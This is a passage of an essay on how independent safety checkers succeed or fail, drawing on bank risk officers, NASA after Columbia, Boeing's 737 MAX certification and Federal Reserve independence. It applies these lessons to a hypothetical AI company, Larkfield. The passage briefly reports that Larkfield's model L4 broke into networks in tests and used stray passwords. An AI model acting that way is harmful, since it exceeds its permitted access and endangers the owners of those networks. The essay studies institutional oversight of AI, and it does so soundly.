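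Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli defined as the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11 per cent lower tail risk during the crisis.

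The same pattern appeared over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. When a company's own index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk fell by about 13 per cent. For a company with average tail risk, that would reduce the average loss on a very bad day from 4.7 to 4.1 per cent. This is a worthwhile improvement, but it would not save a bank that had bet heavily on subprime mortgages.

The correlation may arise because cautious banks both take fewer risks and hire powerful CROs, rather than because strong risk managers make banks safer. In support of this explanation, the banks that suffered the worst losses during Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole result, but they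 admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

It is also unclear what the stronger risk managers did. Their banks appeared to have bought fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the biggest banks' disproportionately large holdings.

### When the law required one

Having a chief risk officer (CRO) did not by itself protect a bank. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, 40 per cent of the companies they studied had a CRO in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, the worst year of the financial crisis. Across the whole period, the CRO was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time.

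The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer (CRO) who reported to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared companies that the law forced to change with companies that already complied. It also compared companies just above each threshold with similar ones just below it.

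They found that neither the committees nor the CROs reduced risk. One of the two methods produced weak evidence that appointing a CRO increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, but the new posts don't seem to have caused the drop.

Other studies also disagree about whether chief risk officers (CROs) and risk committees help. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a CRO. Pernell and her colleagues blamed "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. Hines and Peters concluded that financial institutions' voluntary risk committees were largely symbolic. But Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 where the CRO reported to the board, while having a risk committee made no difference. Keys and colleagues, whom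 Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders that paid their risk managers more relative to top executives.

These results are easier to reconcile if a CRO's power matters more than the title. Ellul and Yerramilli measured rank and pay, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted any executive whose title included the word "risk". But the evidence that power helps is mostly correlational, and the better-designed study covers banks near the legal thresholds, not the very large banks that most resemble frontier AI companies.

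Larkfield could comply with a rule like Dodd-Frank's by giving its head of safety testing a new title. Paying her like a top executive might do more for her standing, provided the extra money came as salary. Ellul and Yerramilli left shares and options out of the CRO's pay when they measured his importance. More shares would only give Larkfield's head of safety testing another reason to want L4 launched.

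### How NASA lost its engineers' warnings

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The official account, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), established that the foam had damaged the wing's protective edge and that NASA's engineers had worried about the wing while the shuttle was still in orbit.

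The engineers tried three times to have the wing photographed, which the military might have been able to do. The chair of the mission management team asked her colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. Nobody claimed one, and she ended the effort. The engineers had made some of their requests through their own departments instead of the mission's chain of command, so the managers she asked didn't know who wanted the pictures.

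Without them, the engineers had to estimate the damage, partly with a computer tool calibrated on far smaller debris. They concluded that the shuttle could probably return safely. Their doubts became less prominent as the analysis moved up to senior managers.

Managers had in effect reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but now they had to show it was unsafe, without the pictures that could have proved it. Larkfield's product manager would do the same if he told the head of safety testing to prove that real networks are full of stray passwords but gave her no time to examine those networks.

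One engineer wrote an email calling the refusal to seek pictures wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. Safety staff attended the important meetings but didn't press the question, and their organisation got much of its money from the shuttle programme.

Foam had also hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and each safe landing made the next strike look less serious. After a large piece fell off during a launch in October 2002, managers chose not to classify the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have forced them to address it before the next flight. The investigators saw similarities to the 1986 Challenger disaster in NASA's safety culture, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. They also noted that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40 per cent in the 1990s.

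### The authority NASA built afterwards

The investigators recommended an *independent technical authority*, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards and alone decide when the programme could depart from them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators. At a minimum, according to the list published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would run the systems for reporting hazards and failures, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

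At Larkfield, such an authority would have classified L4. The chief executive would still have controlled the launch date and the budget, but only within the limits the authority set.

NASA first put technical authority under its chief engineer, who gave individual experts warrants to make decisions about particular systems or technical fields. It later moved most of this work to the engineering and safety organisations at its field centres. The move brought the authority closer to the people who know the hardware, but also placed it in centres whose other staff rely for work on the projects it checks. By 2007 NASA's rules recognised separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their funding still comes from outside the projects they check.

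NASA also set up a formal way to disagree. Anyone on a project may agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. If someone files one, people from each side write a joint memo with the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendation. The memo goes to the next level of management and technical authority. A dissenter who loses there can appeal again, as far as NASA's administrator. Managers must record their decision in writing and give it to the dissenter.

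The joint memo would be useful at Larkfield. The product manager and the head of safety testing agree that L4 broke in three times and used a stray password twice. If both had to sign a statement of those facts, nobody could send the safety committee a report that mentioned only a 5 per cent success rate. But someone has to be willing to start the process, and the Columbia engineer kept his objection to himself even after writing it down.

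When a decision could endanger people's lives, NASA's rules also require the consent of those who will bear the risk, or of someone who speaks for them. Astronauts can give or refuse consent, but nobody at the launch meeting speaks for the strangers whose networks L4 might break into.

The shuttle's later record is weak evidence that these reforms worked. NASA flew it 22 more times without losing a crew before retiring it in 2011. Even at the earlier rate of two disasters in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

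### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

American airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has too few experts to check everything, so it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer judge on its behalf whether parts of a design meet its standards. The manufacturer still pays and supervises these employees.

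The most detailed account of how this worked on the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and judged harshly, but they drew on Boeing's own records and other official reviews. Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for more than 60 representatives. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

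The FAA had also weakened its direct link with the people acting for it. Under an older system, it appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the system it introduced between 2005 and 2009, Boeing chose and managed the representatives, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's experts. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, engineers feared for their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought the new system had lost that check.

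Boeing's representatives noticed several problems with MCAS but didn't tell the FAA. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". The test cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react. Several representatives knew about it, but none reported it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.

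In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The concern never reached the FAA. Earlier, in 2013, Boeing employees had worried that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and a representative had approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

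### What pressure did they report?

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. The committee's staff write in one place that 39 per cent of the representatives had experienced "undue pressure", and in another that 39 per cent of those who responded had perceived potential undue pressure. The second description is weaker, but either would be worrying in a group whose job was to be impartial. The survey also found that 29 per cent were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported such pressure, which is at least as important. Two senior managers of the MAX programme knew about the survey but told the committee's staff that they didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem.

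The FAA sent Boeing letters in June 2019 and March 2020 about investigations into possible pressure on these employees, according to Claims Journal (2020).

Staff at the FAA also felt pressure. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, senior managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in ways that favoured Boeing. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents said they didn't report concerns because they believed nobody would address them. One wrote of meetings with Boeing, "It feels like we are showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to, but the responses still came from nearly 900 people.

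A direct route to the board didn't help either. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, had warned executives in 2018 that exhausted workers were making mistakes and asked them to pause production. He wrote to every Boeing director on 19 February 2019. None of them replied, and the second aircraft crashed less than three weeks later. The committee's staff found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash, but the directors couldn't have known that when they ignored his letter.

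### What changed in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must approve the individual engineers who act for it and assign safety advisers to communicate with them directly. Managers who interfere with these engineers' work expose the company to fines. Manufacturers must disclose more information about safety-critical systems. The FAA can't delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to them. The law also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

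These changes address nearly every step at which information about MCAS went missing. But the manufacturer still employs the people who act for the FAA. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised this system and given managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about salaries and who would be laid off first. A frontier AI company that gave its safety staff a veto and promised not to fire them would have the same problem, because managers could still punish them through their pay.

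### Borrowing from independent agencies

Governments have faced a similar problem when they want officials to resist the government of the day. A president facing an election might want low interest rates even if they caused inflation later, so American law limits the White House's control over the Federal Reserve, the central bank. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) explains that the Federal Reserve's governors serve 14-year terms that end at different times, and that a president can legally remove them only for good cause. It also explains that the Federal Reserve pays its costs from interest on government securities, so neither the president nor Congress has to approve its budget each year.

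Caputo would adapt these protections for the teams that assess models inside AI companies. When he wrote, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and membership rotated every year. The board relied on this group to tell it when to overrule the chief executive. Caputo proposes requiring the board to approve appointments, protecting members from removal, and setting aside money for their work that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

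Larkfield could apply the last idea by putting $300 million into a separate fund. If the fund earned 5 per cent a year, it would produce $15 million annually, enough to pay for the ten-person standing opposition described earlier, but not for much computing power. The chief executive then couldn't cut the office's staff budget after an unwelcome report. The fund would have to avoid Larkfield's own shares, or its income would depend on the company's success.

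Caputo acknowledges that independent teams would slow decisions and use money that could go towards beneficial products. He notes that American courts have become less willing to accept limits on a president's power to dismiss officials, partly for similar reasons. He thinks the case for independence is stronger inside an AI company, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, while a company also has to make a profit.

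But a company's protections are easier to remove. A president who dislikes the Federal Reserve's independence can't repeal the law that created it, whereas Larkfield's board could drop the protections at its next meeting unless the company had put them in its certificate of incorporation or promised them to a state attorney general.

### Five protections compared

The arrangements differ in who receives the checkers' reports, who pays for their work, who can dismiss them, what they can see and what they can stop.

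| Checker | Reports to | Who pays | Can stop | Can see | Protection from dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank CRO under Dodd-Frank | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | The bank | Whatever the bank allows | Risks across the bank | No special protection |
| Technical authority proposed after Columbia | Officials outside the shuttle programme | NASA headquarters | Departures from technical standards | Hazard and failure reports, which it runs | Separation from the programme's managers |
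| Boeing's representatives before 2020 | Boeing managers | Boeing | Approval of the design work delegated to them | Boeing's designs and tests | Little, since Boeing controlled their jobs |
| Federal Reserve governors | Congress, through reports and testimony | The Federal Reserve, from its own income | Changes in interest rates they oppose, by majority | Economic data and banks' records | Long terms, with removal only for cause |

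Boeing's representatives had excellent access and some formal power to withhold approval, but they depended on Boeing for their jobs and had poor lines of communication with the FAA. The FAA's engineers didn't work for Boeing, but they were too few and too badly informed to use their independence. NASA's safety staff were present when managers discussed the foam, but they were partly funded by the programme they were checking.

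A check can therefore fail because of one missing protection, even if the others are good. Suppose Larkfield's head of safety testing has to learn about a dangerous flaw, report it, reach someone who can stop the launch, and persuade that person, and has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step. The check then works about 66 per cent of the time. If fear of losing her job cuts her chance of reporting the flaw to 30 per cent, the check works only about 22 per cent of the time. Giving her perfect access to the logs, so that she is certain to learn about the flaw, would raise that to just 24 per cent.

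### Where AI differs

Engineers and bankers have better measurements than AI companies do. A bank can count its bad loans, and an aircraft designer can measure the force on a wing, but Larkfield's staff can't agree on how to count L4's break-ins. An independent authority over technical standards is less useful when nobody knows what the standards should be, though it might still help because it would at least choose them before seeing the results.

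AI companies also have fewer failures to learn from. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had 980 yearly observations of 94 bank holding companies. Five frontier AI developers would need 196 years to produce as many. Economists therefore can't use the method they used to study CROs to test whether a powerful safety chief makes an AI company safer. They will have to rely on detailed investigations of single incidents, like the one into Columbia.

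A long safe record can mislead people too. Only one passenger died on an American airline between 2010 and 2018, although the airlines made more than 10 million flights a year. The House committee's staff believe this success made Boeing and the FAA complacent. An AI company that has released ten models without a catastrophe has far less evidence of safety than the airlines had, but its managers may feel just as confident.

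Aviation also differs in having an outside regulator. Boeing's representatives worked under the FAA, which could refuse to certify the aircraft and eventually grounded the MAX. A frontier AI company in the United States doesn't need a similar certificate to launch a model. If its internal checks fail, there may not be even a weak outside check before release.

AI companies also work much faster. The FAA and Boeing divided the certification work for the MAX in 2013, and the FAA certified it in March 2017. Gomez and colleagues estimated that major AI releases come roughly 110 days apart, and at that pace a company would launch at least ten models in the same period. A formal dissent that goes through several levels of management could easily take longer than the eleven days before L4's launch, so Larkfield would have to shorten the appeals or delay the launch until they finished.

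One advantage of speed is that many tests of an AI model are easy to repeat. Larkfield could run its break-in test 200 times in three weeks, while NASA couldn't launch that many shuttles to see how often foam broke a wing.
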